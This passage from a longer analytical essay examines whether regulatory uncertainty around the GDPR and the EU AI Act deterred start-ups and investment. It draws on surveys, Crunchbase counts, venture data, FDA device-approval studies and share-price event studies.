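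Vinals Musquera and Brennen, writing for Brookings three months earlier, also warn against blaming regulation for Europe's weaker technology sector and mention fragmented laws and small venture markets. But they think the GDPR's obligations have, broadly, probably harmed innovation, though they call the evidence mixed. They add that some of the harm may come from uncertainty about how to comply. Tomić and Dragičević, by contrast, conclude that the GDPR did not suppress innovation at all.

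The two papers differ even more over the years before a rule is settled. According to the Brookings essay, an unclear future holds companies back. Tomić and Dragičević found the opposite pattern in patents. Patenting rose with the total number of EU privacy policy documents published by each year, from the 2012 proposal to later laws and rulings. Once they included this total, the start of the GDPR made almost no difference to patenting. They argue that companies respond to a growing signal that the EU is serious, long before any legal duty applies.

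The count doesn't measure how settled the rules were, so this result isn't a serious problem for the claim that uncertainty deters. The Schrems II ruling, which upset an arrangement that companies had relied on, raises the count by one, and so does the adoption of the final text. Because the total can only go up, it will also tend to match anything else that grows over the same years, even though Tomić and Dragičević allowed for a steady trend. Their result shows that a long and unfinished debate about privacy didn't stop companies from inventing security technology. Those companies could expect more customers under almost any version of the law, so they had little reason to wait for the final one.

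## Start-ups and investment while the EU AI Act was being settled

The GDPR kept roughly the same shape from proposal to final text, so companies could prepare early with little risk of preparing for the wrong law. The AI Act changed far more. Between the Commission's proposal in April 2021 and the political agreement in December 2023, legislators added rules for general-purpose AI models, which the proposal had hardly considered, and they argued until the last weeks about how strict those rules should be.

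### What a developer could not know

The Commission modelled its proposal on EU product safety law, under which a maker checks a product against set requirements before selling it and national authorities monitor the market afterwards. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* that this approach assumes products have a specific purpose. That was true of a screening tool for job applicants, which the proposal listed as high-risk, but not of a language model, which has no particular purpose until somebody builds a product on it. In 2021 a company training such a model could reasonably think the law would not regulate it.

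Gabriele Mazzini, who wrote the proposal, later said that a law spanning all industries "inevitably ends up being too broad" (*The inside story of the EU's AI Act*, an interview on the website of the investor Brighteye Ventures). He thought it might have been more manageable to begin with a few clear high-risk uses, and he regretted the lack of real exemptions for small firms.

The member states' governments agreed on their version of the AI Act in December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They extended the law to general-purpose AI but wanted the Commission to work out the details after it entered into force, according to Science|Business' *Sprawling AI Act may deprive European start-ups of investment* (2023). The president of a European financial technology association complained that nobody knew what this would mean for open-source software. In June 2023 the European Parliament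 voted for duties on every developer of a "foundation model", whatever its use. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers just follow codes of conduct instead.

The 2021 proposal contained no exemption for open source. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) describes how the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and LAION, a German non-profit, publicly lobbied for one, Macron on behalf of developers such as the French start-up Mistral. Parliament's version exempted open-source components but not foundation models. The final law lets developers who release a general-purpose model under an open licence skip most of the technical documentation, unless the model is among the most powerful. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

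| Version | Maker of a screening tool for job applicants | Developer of a large language model |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021, Commission | High-risk | No duties of its own |
| December 2022, member states | High-risk unless its output is "purely accessory" to the decision | Some high-risk duties, details to follow later |
| June 2023, Parliament | High-risk if it poses a significant risk | Duties for every foundation model |
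| December 2023, agreement | High-risk, because it profiles people | Basic duties, and heavier ones for the most powerful models |

The screening tool was on the high-risk list throughout, so its maker mostly had to wait to learn how to comply. The model developer did not know until December 2023 whether the law would cover it. Mistral was in that position, yet it raised €105 million in June 2023, in the same week as Parliament's vote, and a further €385 million in December. This suggests that uncertainty alone does not deter investors, though one company with famous founders is weak evidence. Mistral's investors risked losing a race if they waited, which in investment theory is a good reason to go ahead.

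### The line at 10²⁵ operations

The December 2023 agreement created two levels of duties for general-purpose models. Every developer must write documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, respect copyright and summarise the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

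The Act presumes systemic risk if a model's training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single calculations on numbers with decimals. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second would take about 317 years to reach that threshold, while 10,000 such chips would take less than 12 days. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the run would cost about $5.6 million, excluding staff, data and failed experiments. A well-funded start-up could pay that, so the heavier duties for models with systemic risk could apply to start-ups as well as the largest companies.

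A numerical threshold is unusually predictable because a developer can calculate a model's training operations before it spends the money. But exceeding this threshold only creates a presumption of systemic risk. The developer can argue that its model poses no such risk, and the Commission can add smaller models to the list or change the threshold.

The lower boundary, which determines when a model counts as general-purpose, took longer to settle. The Act's articles gave no figure for it, and the preamble gave only a rough one of at least a billion weights. The Act also left open whether a start-up that retrains someone else's model becomes the developer of a new one and takes on a developer's duties. The Commission answered both questions in guidelines published on 18 July 2025, 15 days before the duties began. As a rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if its training used more than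 10²³ operations and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. A firm that modifies a model takes on the duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, that means over 3 × 10²⁴, far more than ordinary retraining takes. Many small firms therefore learned just before the deadline that the duties were unlikely to apply to them.

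The code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, was also late. It appeared on 10 July 2025, after the Act's deadline of 2 May. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright and safety, and the safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Dozens of start-up leaders and investors signed open letters asking the EU to "stop the clock", according to Vestbee, a news site for start-ups. They complained about unclear rules and late guidelines.

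Models already on the market on 2 August 2025 got two more years to comply. A leading model often has a better successor within a year, so the extra time could cover its whole commercial life, and the theory of grandfathering predicts a rush to release before the deadline. The largest developers don't seem to have cared much about the deadline. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August and OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. Both companies had signed the code of practice, and the Commission couldn't fine anybody under these rules for another year, so the extra time probably mattered little to them.

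### High-risk products and the missing standards

A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that already needs an independent safety check under EU law, or because it has one of the listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring or border control. Lewis and colleagues explain that the first group is certified through the product's existing system, while makers in the second group mostly certify themselves. Remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, is an exception.

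A system in a use that the Act lists as high-risk is exempt from the duties if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished or prepares for a human assessment. A system that profiles people is never exempt. Software that ranks applicants is therefore high-risk, while software that only converts their CVs into one file format probably isn't. Many products fall between these two examples. The Commission's guidelines, which were due in February 2026 with practical examples, are still a draft.

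The missing technical standards matter even more. The Act requires, for example, that a high-risk system be appropriately accurate and its training data sufficiently representative. According to Lewis and colleagues, the Commission asked the European standards bodies to turn these requirements into technical specifications in ten areas. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply. Without a standard, it has to show compliance itself, and it may find out whether its evidence was sufficient only when an authority investigates.

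Under the 2024 text, the high-risk duties were to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for products such as medical devices. Systems of either kind already on the market before 2 August 2026 would have to comply only if their design later changed significantly, although suppliers to public authorities had to comply by August 2030 in any case. The law firm Taylor Wessing, in *When is a medical device including AI subject to the AI Act?*, considered the lack of guidance particularly acute for makers of devices already on sale or due to launch around August 2026. Early that year, a company with a nearly finished screening tool had a reason to launch before the deadline, while one still a year from launch had a reason to wait for the standards. Legislators then postponed the start just before it arrived, so a firm that had rushed to meet the deadline had not needed to.

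*“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) describes how companies decided whether to prepare for the AI Act or wait. It draws on 15 interviews held in September and October 2025 and a workshop with companies, associations and civil society groups. The head of compliance at Tiplu, a medical software company, asked "what do we actually need to do already, and what should we postpone". She was weighing new compliance processes against spending on innovation. Other firms had started early. Empion, which sells recruitment software, had already begun analysing risks and testing its systems, and its head of research called the requirements feasible.

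Some of the doubt was about duplicated compliance work. The bank N26 estimated that about 90% of the Act's conformity assessment overlapped with German banking rules it already followed. The Act adds little work for such a bank if authorities accept its existing paperwork, but otherwise the bank has to repeat much of it. The software company SAP pointed out that one European law is easier to follow than 27 national ones, so Europe might have had more legal uncertainty without the Act. Hacker and colleagues chose their participants for variety, and the German AI Association supported the study, so it shows what kinds of problems firms had but not how common they were.

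### What start-ups and investors said they would do

In late 2022, while EU governments were finishing their version of the AI Act, appliedAI's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022) asked 113 start-ups and other AI developers in six EU countries what they expected from the law. appliedAI, a Munich organisation that promotes the use of AI, worked with national AI associations on the survey. Fifteen venture capital funds answered a second questionnaire.

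A third of the start-ups thought that their main product would be high-risk, and about another 15% weren't sure. The Commission's impact assessment had estimated that 5 to 15% of all AI systems would be high-risk, whereas each start-up classified only its main product. A company that makes software for hospitals may also be more likely to join an AI association, and to answer a survey about regulation, than one that makes a photo filter. The gap still matters for investment, because a founder who believes that the product is high-risk will plan for the heavier duties, whatever the true share turns out to be.

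Half of the start-ups expected the Act to slow AI development. According to the survey's summary, 16% were considering stopping work on AI or moving outside the EU, but a later page gives about 12%. The two figures may use different denominators, since companies could tick several answers and the 113 companies gave 142. Eighteen answers would be 16% of the companies but between 12% and 13% of the answers. Either figure represents fewer than 20 firms. On the later page, about 16% expected the Act to help their business.

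The funds were more pessimistic, and about three-quarters expected the Act to make European AI start-ups less competitive. Till Klein, who co-wrote the survey, told Science|Business that most of the funds said they would turn to European companies outside AI or to AI companies outside Europe. One fund had already moved the first important high-risk start-up in its portfolio to the United States because of the regulatory risk. Herman Kienhuis of Curiosity, a fund that specialises in AI, thought instead that compliance could become a selling point for high-risk products.

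One respondent shows how uncertainty can reach a start-up through its customers. The company was developing a system to predict dangerous rises in brain pressure among intensive-care patients. Certification under medical device law alone would cost €300,000 to €400,000 and mean waiting about a year. The company couldn't estimate what the Act would add, and the legal departments of the hospitals it hoped to sell to preferred doing nothing to doing something wrong. Its founder was seriously considering leaving medicine for music software. Buyers can postpone purchases just as firms postpone investment in the option theory described earlier, and a start-up may run out of money before they decide.

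These intentions are weak evidence. A start-up risks nothing by telling a survey that it may leave, and saying so might persuade legislators to soften the text. The organisations running the survey also wanted a softer text, and their report recommends a narrower definition of high-risk. About a third of the start-ups had not looked into the Act before they received the questionnaire. The respondents were answering questions about a draft that lacked most of the final exceptions, and 45% classed their own system as general-purpose, a figure that would probably be far lower under the 2025 guidelines. Nobody seems to have checked how many of the firms that talked about leaving left.

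Reports of past behaviour are better evidence than stated plans. In a survey that Semafor covered in October 2025 (*Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*), a third of European developers at small technology companies had removed or downgraded features to comply with requirements, and 60% had not. Most of the changes concerned data handling and safety checks. The AI Act's high-risk duties hadn't started by then, so many of the changes were probably due to older laws such as the GDPR.

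### Whether fewer start-ups appeared

Counts of new companies do not depend on survey answers. Crunchbase, a commercial database of young companies and their funding, lists more than 55,000 AI start-ups for 2005 to 2023. A difference-in-differences comparison of these records shows that AI start-up formation in the EU fell significantly relative to the United States after the Act was proposed in April 2021. The result holds under several checks, including adding the rest of the world to the comparison and accounting for the GDPR.

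This appears to be the most direct evidence that the Act discouraged founders years before it applied. But as in the GDPR studies, a boom in the United States would look like a fall in Europe. If Europe kept producing 100 AI start-ups a quarter while the United States went from 200 to 250, the method would report a 20% relative fall in Europe, even if no European founder had changed plans.

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a plausible reason for America to have pulled ahead of Europe. *Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2025) compares industries by how much of their work generative AI could affect. Once the technology had spread, the more exposed industries saw 20% more start-up formation than the others. A growing share of the new firms sold AI products, so the boom would raise a count of AI start-ups. If American founders reacted sooner or in greater numbers, some of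 Europe's relative decline reflects an American boom. But about 19 of the 32 months between the Act's proposal and the end of 2023 came before ChatGPT, so it can't account for the whole period. The separate figures for 2021 and 2022 are therefore more informative than the average.

Crunchbase also adds many companies late, often when they first raise money, so a count made soon after 2023 will miss a lot of the firms founded in 2022 and 2023. This doesn't distort a comparison between Europe and the United States if the same share is missing in both. But if the database has found 75% of the American firms and only 60% of the European ones, the number of European firms will appear to have fallen by 20% relative to American ones even if nothing has changed. A longer delay in Europe is plausible, because start-ups there tend to raise their first money from smaller investors who attract less press.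 Repeating the count a few years later would show how much of the fall was real.

The use of the label "AI" also changes over time. AI World's *AI investment in the west* (2026) finds in Crunchbase data that the share of funding rounds tagged as AI peaked at around 7% in about 2019 in both the EU and the United States, then declined. This may be because companies had used the label loosely and investors later became stricter about it. After April 2021, European founders had another reason to drop the label, because calling a product "analytics" might seem to keep it outside the proposed law. A count of AI start-ups would miss a company that did this, as if it had never been founded.

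Interest rates are the third difficulty. Central banks raised them sharply in 2022 and 2023, which made risky young companies less attractive everywhere. American rates rose earlier and further than European ones, so rates alone would lead one to expect the larger fall in the United States. But Europe depends on foreign investors for large deals. According to the European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025), EU investors provide most of the money in small AI rounds, but their participation drops to 26% in deals above €25 million. When foreign investors retreat, European founders are less likely to raise a large round later, which makes starting a company less attractive. The Act was also proposed in 2021, the year venture investment peaked worldwide, so the decline that followed can look like an effect of the proposal even if it was not.

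The appliedAI survey found that a year and a half after the proposal, about a third of AI start-ups, many of them in contact with AI associations, still hadn't looked into it, and neither had 40% of the funds. People can't be put off by a law they don't know about, so a sudden fall in the summer of 2021 would more likely have another cause, though an effect that grew slowly through 2022 and 2023 would be believable.

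The same Crunchbase records show only a slight and temporary effect from the GDPR, even though it was a binding law with large fines. Perhaps an unsettled proposal deters founders more than a settled law, as the claim about uncertainty predicts, or perhaps the years after 2021 were different for the reasons above. Start-up counts alone can't show which explanation is right. Even if the Act was the cause, the April 2021 proposal created both an expected cost and doubt about its size. The records stop just as the December 2023 agreement removed some of that doubt, so they can't show whether start-ups recovered in 2024 or 2025, which would have been the best sign that founders had been waiting.

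### Healthcare and patents

Healthcare should be among the sectors the Act harms most, since many AI medical devices need an independent check and are therefore high-risk. *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (Graham and Nur Akcan, 2026) tracked regulatory approvals of AI devices, patent filings for AI healthcare products and venture funding for AI healthcare companies over six years, looking for a change after the Act was announced. It found no sustained, statistically significant change in approvals or patents. The exception was the OECD's data, where average values differed between EU and non-EU countries.

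It is easy to read too much into that exception, because it compares average levels, and Europe had much less venture capital than the United States long before 2021. Over the past decade, annual venture investment averaged 0.2% of GDP in the EU and 0.7% in the United States, according to NBER.

The lack of change in the other series is also only weak evidence that the proposal did no harm. A device takes years to develop, so many of the approvals in 2022 or 2023 went to projects that began before the proposal. Medical companies are also used to regulators. They already have the quality systems that the Act requires, and a stricter medical device law began to apply in May 2021, a month after the proposal. The Act added to rules they already followed, whereas a maker of recruitment software had never needed a certificate. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that the proposal caused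 a collapse in medical AI, but it provides little evidence about start-ups in fields that the EU had not regulated before.

AI patent applications to the European Patent Office rose by 97.9% from the EU and by 78.6% from the United States between the 2016–20 average and 2021, according to Tomić and Dragičević. Their post-proposal period covers only 2021, and much of the research behind that year's applications was finished before the proposal came out in April. When they compared Europe's share with a combination of other countries that had matched it earlier, they found a small gain that could easily be due to chance. The EU was also planning large subsidies for computer chips and digital research at the time, so they attribute the pattern to rules and industrial policy together.

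### How much money reached European AI companies

In 2025, AI companies in the EU raised $15.8 billion in venture capital, 6% of the world total, according to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. American companies raised $194 billion, or 75%, while Chinese companies raised $13.9 billion and British companies $13.8 billion.

Most of the gap in AI investment between Europe and the United States comes from Europe having less venture capital overall. According to the European Commission's report, venture investment between 2020 and 2025 totalled €1.33 trillion in the United States, with 34% going to AI, and €252 billion in Europe, with 18% going to AI. AI investment was therefore about €452 billion in the United States and €45 billion in Europe. If European investors had also put 34% into AI, the European figure would have been about €86 billion,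 still less than a fifth of the American one. An AI law can plausibly affect the share that goes to AI, but it can hardly explain why Europe has so much less venture capital. A slowly growing AI share is what one would expect if the Act were deterring some investors. By 2025 AI made up 27% of European venture investment, compared with nearly 50% worldwide in the first half of that year.

The EU's share of world investment in AI start-ups changed little while legislators negotiated the Act. OECD figures that appliedAI quoted in 2022 put it at 6%, the same as in 2025. The United States then had 53% and China 23%, so the later American gain came more from China's share than from Europe's. Europe appears to have fallen behind after the proposal when compared only with the United States, but its share of the world total did not change. The Crunchbase result may partly reflect the same choice of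 comparison.

A few very large deals make yearly totals hard to interpret. In 2025, deals above $100 million accounted for about 73% of AI venture money worldwide, and five deals for nearly a quarter. Three deals brought in about half of the British total, and Mistral's €1.7 billion round alone was roughly an eighth of what all EU companies raised. The median deal was $5 million. A total can therefore rise because one company did well while hundreds of small ones struggled, and the claim about uncertainty mainly concerns the small ones. The OECD also warns that small companies' deals are the ones the database most often adds late.

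The number of companies raising money for the first time would be a closer measure of entry. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, lists 1,073 first-time AI financings in the United States, 116 in Britain, 67 in Germany and 59 in France. Britain, which has no AI Act, had about 1.7 times as many as Germany. But Britain also had a larger venture market before 2021, so only a comparison over time could show whether the Act widened the difference.

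There is no sign that the agreement of December 2023 set off the catch-up boom that Stokey's model predicts when investors have been waiting for rules. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) finds no rebound in the EU above the 2021 level. Worldwide, AI venture investment fell by about half between 2021 and 2023, from $257.3 billion to $123.6 billion, and was back at $258.7 billion by 2025, so Europe shared in the global recovery but did no better. In 2025, however, investors still had no standards or high-risk guidelines, and the code of practice was only a few months old, so those waiting for a settled AI Act had no reason to return yet.

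## Why small developers and large incumbents fare differently

Some of a firm's compliance spending doesn't depend on how much it sells. A tool for screening job applicants needs one risk assessment and one set of technical documents whether it has ten customers or ten thousand. This is the simplest reason an unsettled rule might stop a start-up but leave an incumbent's plans unchanged.

### A cost that doesn't grow with the firm

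In the earlier example, the start-up spends 10 on a product worth 16 under a lenient rule and 6 under a strict one, so the strict rule lowers the product's value by 10. Suppose it lowers the value of every firm's project by the same 10. An incumbent plans a project ten times larger, which costs 100 and will be worth 160 under the lenient rule or 150 under the strict one. The incumbent profits under either rule, so learning which one will apply would not change its decision. Investing now brings an average profit of 55, while waiting brings the same profit a year later, which is worth 50 today.

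| Project | Worth under a lenient or strict rule | Invest now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up (costs 10), strict rule takes 10 | 16 or 6 | 1 | 2.73 |
| Incumbent (costs 100), strict rule takes 10 | 160 or 150 | 55 | 50 |
| Incumbent (costs 100), strict rule takes 100 | 160 or 60 | 10 | 27.3 |

A large incumbent also waits if the cost of the rule grows with sales, as it might if the law required a person to review every rejected application. If the incumbent is ten times the start-up's size, its costs and expected returns are both ten times as large, so its size gives it no reason to act sooner.

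With a fixed cost of 10, a project needs to be just over one and a half times the size of the start-up's, not ten times, to be worth starting at once. The incumbent would wait only if the strict rule cost it more than about 65. A fixed cost therefore separates very small projects from all the others, and a well-funded start-up such as Mistral may be on the same side as the incumbents.

If both firms knew the rule would cost 5, the average of the two possibilities, both would invest immediately. Uncertainty delays only the start-up. But if both knew the strict rule was coming, the start-up would never build its product, while the incumbent would still gain 50. In this example, a strict rule known in advance favours the incumbent more than uncertainty does.

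The incumbent's launch also makes it harder for the start-up to wait. If the start-up expects to lose too much from the incumbent's head start, it does better to launch now, even though it then has an even chance of losing 4, which a firm with a single product may not survive.

### Lawyers, other products and access to rule-makers

An incumbent with a legal department has already paid much of the cost of finding out what a rule requires. For *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janßen, Kesler and colleagues asked 650 German app developers in October 2019 about difficulties complying with the EU's privacy law. About 36% cited a lack of knowledge of its details, and developers mentioned the cost of legal advice and data protection officers. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745*, a paper on medical software, also describes a lack of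 knowledge as an obstacle to entering the market, especially for start-ups.

A large firm's own lawyers can also hold it back. In *Stuck in translation*, which collected views on digital health, a project manager at a drug company called the company's compliance and legal staff "a major obstacle" because they had little experience of the field and found the rules confusing. Participants from drug and device companies said that years of strict approval processes had made their firms cautious, so the lack of clear rules kept them out of digital health.

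An incumbent usually has other products, too, and a rule that ruins one may not affect the rest. In the theoretical model in Dicks and Fulghieri's *Uncertainty, Investor Sentiment, and Innovation* (2021), investors who don't know a project's odds of success, and dislike not knowing, are more optimistic about an innovation when they can back several uncertain projects at once. A venture fund can do this, but a founder usually has only one company. Even a fund gets little protection if the same rule applies to everything it owns. For example, the AI Act's high-risk duties would apply to all ten companies in a fund that held only recruitment-software companies, whereas an incumbent might sell accounting software and cloud storage as well as recruitment software.

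Large firms may also have more influence over the final rule. Most of the letters to US regulators about the mortgage rule came from large banks, and Vinals Musquera and Brennen note that some firms respond to uncertainty by getting more involved in policy-making. Supporters of open models have accused larger rivals of using this influence to prolong doubts about open release. Smaller firms can have influence too. The French president lobbied on behalf of Mistral when it was less than a year old.

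### Investors, and the cost of going first

Uncertainty about a rule can make it more expensive for companies to raise money. Shen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty*, measured how much attention managers and analysts gave to AI on listed companies' conference calls. Shen argues that new opportunities from AI lower the return investors expect, while uncertainty about its regulation raises that return by exposing companies to political risk. The expected return matters a great deal to a young company. One that will be worth 100 in five years is worth about 62 today to investors who want 10% a year, but only about 50 to investors who want 15%.

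An incumbent can pay for a new product out of its existing revenue, but a start-up has to accept investors' terms. If the start-up's only product is in doubt, its investors bear the whole risk. Some may prefer a company they can monitor closely. Jin and colleagues found that after the GDPR took effect, the lead investors in completed rounds tended to be located closer to the start-ups they backed.

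Medical devices can help show whether firms short of money avoid the most uncertain markets. *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) is the source of the Brookings essay's figure on approval times, and an earlier version in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (Stern, 2014) sets out the tests. Stern studied 847 high-risk devices, such as pacemakers and breast implants, whose makers applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 1977 and 2007. The FDA sorts devices into narrow categories, and the first device in a category spent 34% (7.2 months) longer under review than the first device submitted after its approval.

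A pioneer typically had the market to itself for 3.8 years, so a 7.2-month delay is a serious loss. Stern put the cost of the delay at about 7% of the average $94 million cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. In Europe a long review also uses up patent protection, because a patent's term runs from filing. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* points out that device makers there, unlike drug companies, have no legal way to get the time back.

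Stern found the reverse for new drugs, where each later drug for the same disease took about 2% longer to approve. The FDA has long specified what a drug application must contain, but devices vary so much that their makers often don't learn what evidence the FDA wants until after they apply. In one case Stern retells, Acorn Cardiovascular believed in 2002 that its device for shrinking enlarged hearts was close to approval, but the FDA recommended a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost $30 million.

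Reviewers' unfamiliarity with the technology does not seem to explain the slow reviews. Stern tested this on heart devices, using the fact that the FDA sometimes puts familiar technology in a new category. The agency approved the first implanted defibrillator in 1984, but from 1997 it put some new designs in categories of their own, although it already understood how defibrillators worked. Across eight groups of heart devices, the first device in a new category still took five to seven months longer, and being the first of its technology made no reliable difference beyond that.

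Reviews got faster when the FDA gave clear instructions. Between 2008 and 2010, it published four documents telling makers of certain heart devices how it would judge their applications. Average review times then fell by 2.8 to 6.6 months, depending on the device. The agency may have chosen devices that were about to get faster reviews anyway, so Stern also compared them with similar devices that never got such a document. The most cautious estimate was a fall of 6.1 months, or about 41%, but it rests on only 15 applications made after the documents appeared.

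Stern then looked at which companies made the first device in a category. The study counted a heart-device company as short of money if it was privately held, had revenues of no more than $500 million a year and didn't belong to a larger company. Depending on how strictly Stern applied this test, such companies made between 6.9% and 17.2% of the first devices in a category and between 14.3% and 23% of the later ones. The difference is weakly significant under two versions of the test and not significant under the third. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*, an article on a 2015 version of the study, reports that small companies made between 36.4% and 54.5% of the first drugs. The contrast between drugs and devices fits Stern's explanation, but they differ in other ways that could affect who goes first.

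In Stern's model, the delay is equally long for every company but costs more for those with little capital. The data can't quite confirm this because they include only FDA-approved devices. A small company that ran out of money during the review would be missing, so the low share of small companies among pioneers could mean that they chose not to go first or that they tried and failed.

How strict the rules are seems to matter to small device makers as well. Rogers found in *Regulating the Innovators* that when the FDA deregulated devices, companies produced more and better new technology, with the largest gains among smaller, less experienced firms. Deregulation reduces both the cost of approval and any doubt about it, so this finding can't show that doubt alone was the problem.

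Makers of high-risk AI such as screening tools will mostly certify their own products, so missing standards should be a bigger problem for them than slow outside reviews. Makers of AI medical devices may have both problems.

### Customers who keep the big suppliers

A business that builds a supplier's product into its own service has to worry about whether the supplier will obey the law and stay in business. Websites faced this question when the GDPR took effect. Most of them use outside companies to sell advertising, count visitors or host videos. A visitor's browser contacts these companies directly, so researchers can see which ones a site uses. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) recorded which suppliers a visitor in France would encounter on more than 27,000 leading websites during 2018.

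A week after the GDPR began to apply, the sites had cut their links to suppliers by 15%, making three-quarters of the cuts within two days of the deadline. They were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%, mainly because Google and Facebook gained share. Concentration didn't depend on whether a site asked its visitors for consent, so the websites, rather than their visitors, seem to have caused the increase. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may prefer large suppliers because their products are better or because they comply better with the law and so carry less legal risk.

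The number of links and concentration returned to their earlier levels by the end of 2018, except in advertising, where sites still had 6% fewer links and concentration was 6.3% higher. EU regulators didn't fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020. Websites may have relaxed when they saw nobody enforcing the law, which would mean that doubt about enforcement had caused much of the initial cut. But sites had been adding suppliers for more than a decade, and Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group to separate that growth from a recovery.

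Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, in *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration rose. However, *Before and after GDPR* (2021) found almost no change among companies that track users of mobile apps. On an index where 1 means that a single company has the whole market, concentration went from 0.112 in 2017 to 0.115 in 2020. When popular apps counted for more, it fell from 0.071 to 0.067. The findings may not conflict, because comparing 2017 with 2020 would miss a rise that lasted only a few months.

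Evidence from Google's app store concerns small products rather than small suppliers. Janßen and colleagues' study, cited earlier, covered 4.1 million apps between 2016 and 2019. Apps launched after the GDPR took effect had more users on average than earlier ones. A higher fixed cost would have this effect, because developers would launch only apps they expected many people to use. But the law also removed apps that people would have wanted. The number of new apps that went on to reach 10,000 installations fell almost as much as the number of launches.

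One in seven of the German developers in the survey had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch a finished app. One developer had removed several small apps to minimise the risk, blaming an "uncertain as well as non-transparent legal situation". A reply from the University of Oxford (2022) argued that Janßen and colleagues had probably overestimated the exits, because their study had no comparison group and other changes might explain the exits better. They acknowledge that unaffected apps are hard to find, since the GDPR covers any company that handles EU residents' data.

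Evidence on profits is thinner. Vinals Musquera and Brennen describe a study of companies in 61 countries in which those heavily exposed to EU markets lost an average of 8% of their profits and 2% of their sales after the GDPR took effect. Small technology companies lost more, while large IT service providers had no significant fall. Profits fell four times as much as sales, as one might expect if compliance added costs that didn't shrink with sales. These losses came after the law applied, so they are better evidence of the rule's effects than of the effects of the uncertainty before it.

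### Share prices when the Commission proposed the AI Act

*Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper published in August, uses an event study of share prices from April 2021 to infer which companies investors expected the AI Act to help or harm. An event study estimates how a company's shares would have moved without the news, based on the rest of the market, and treats the difference between that estimate and the actual movement as the reaction to the news. If shares that normally move in line with the market rise by 3% when the market rises by 1%, the estimated reaction is 2 percentage points.

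Companies that combined a deeper presence in the EU with faster hiring of AI staff earned higher returns around the time of the proposal. The paper attributes this to "jurisdictional capital", experience with the EU's regulatory environment that helps a company deal with new EU rules. The effect was stronger for high-risk AI, for companies with a stable, concentrated EU presence, and for those with earlier compliance experience. Company size, exposure to foreign markets and lobbying didn't explain it.

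One explanation is that the Act would make Europe expensive for newcomers, so the companies already there would face less competition. Consistent with this, companies established in Europe and expanding in AI went on to earn a larger share of their revenue there when their competitors were less established. Another explanation is that these companies already knew how to document a product and deal with European authorities, so complying would cost them less, especially where the Act's duties were heaviest.

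The results could mean that experienced companies comply more cheaply or that the Act keeps out their rivals. Both accounts can explain all the results, because skill at compliance is worth more when rivals lack it, and a rule keeps out only the firms that find it hard to meet. Product prices might help to tell the two apart. If the Act mainly kept out rivals, customers in Europe should end up paying more for AI products, which need not happen if experienced companies just have lower compliance costs. Share prices can't show which account is right, and a company whose shares return more than others' may only have lost less.

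The finding that company size doesn't explain the stock returns fits poorly with the fixed-cost explanation, which predicts that large companies should gain whether or not they have experience in Europe. A medium-sized European company with years of certified products might do better under the AI Act than a much larger American one. Start-ups don't appear in a study of share prices, so it can show which established companies investors expected to gain, but not whether they gained at the expense of small ones. The study also can't separate the effect of strict rules from the effect of uncertainty about them, since experience would help companies with either.

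Having a business in Europe doesn't always help. *US capital market consequences of the Brussels Effect* finds that the shares of exposed American companies fell around the events that led to the EU's law on sustainability reporting. It attributes the fall to investors demanding a higher return for the risk, much as Shen argues for AI.

### Relief for small firms, and firms that gain

The AI Act includes measures to offset some of these disadvantages. Small firms can document high-risk systems in a simplified form, pay lower fees for independent checks and get priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where firms test products under a regulator's supervision. They also face lower maximum fines. For breaches of the high-risk duties, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly sales, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small one. A start-up with sales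 of €2 million therefore risks €60,000 at most. The lower limit doesn't apply to small makers of general-purpose models.

In the example, the start-up would invest at once if relief cut the strict rule's cost of 10 by about 3.5. A simplified form probably wouldn't save that much, because most of the work is in the testing and risk management that the form describes. Customers can also undo the relief, because a hospital or bank that buys from firms of every size may ask all of them for the same evidence.

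Some small firms build businesses around the rules. Vinals Musquera and Brennen mention start-ups that moved into privacy services or regulatory niches, though others left their markets. Johnson and colleagues found that websites' use of privacy tools more than doubled in 2018, while they were cutting most other kinds of supplier. *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024) reports that fewer than 20 companies provided the pop-ups asking visitors to accept cookies before the GDPR, and 35 did by the end of 2019. The early leader, Iubenda, had more than 40% of the market among the websites studied, but newcomers such as Cookiebot and OneTrust quickly took much of it. Google also offers such a tool, which ranked second on the world's million most popular websites.

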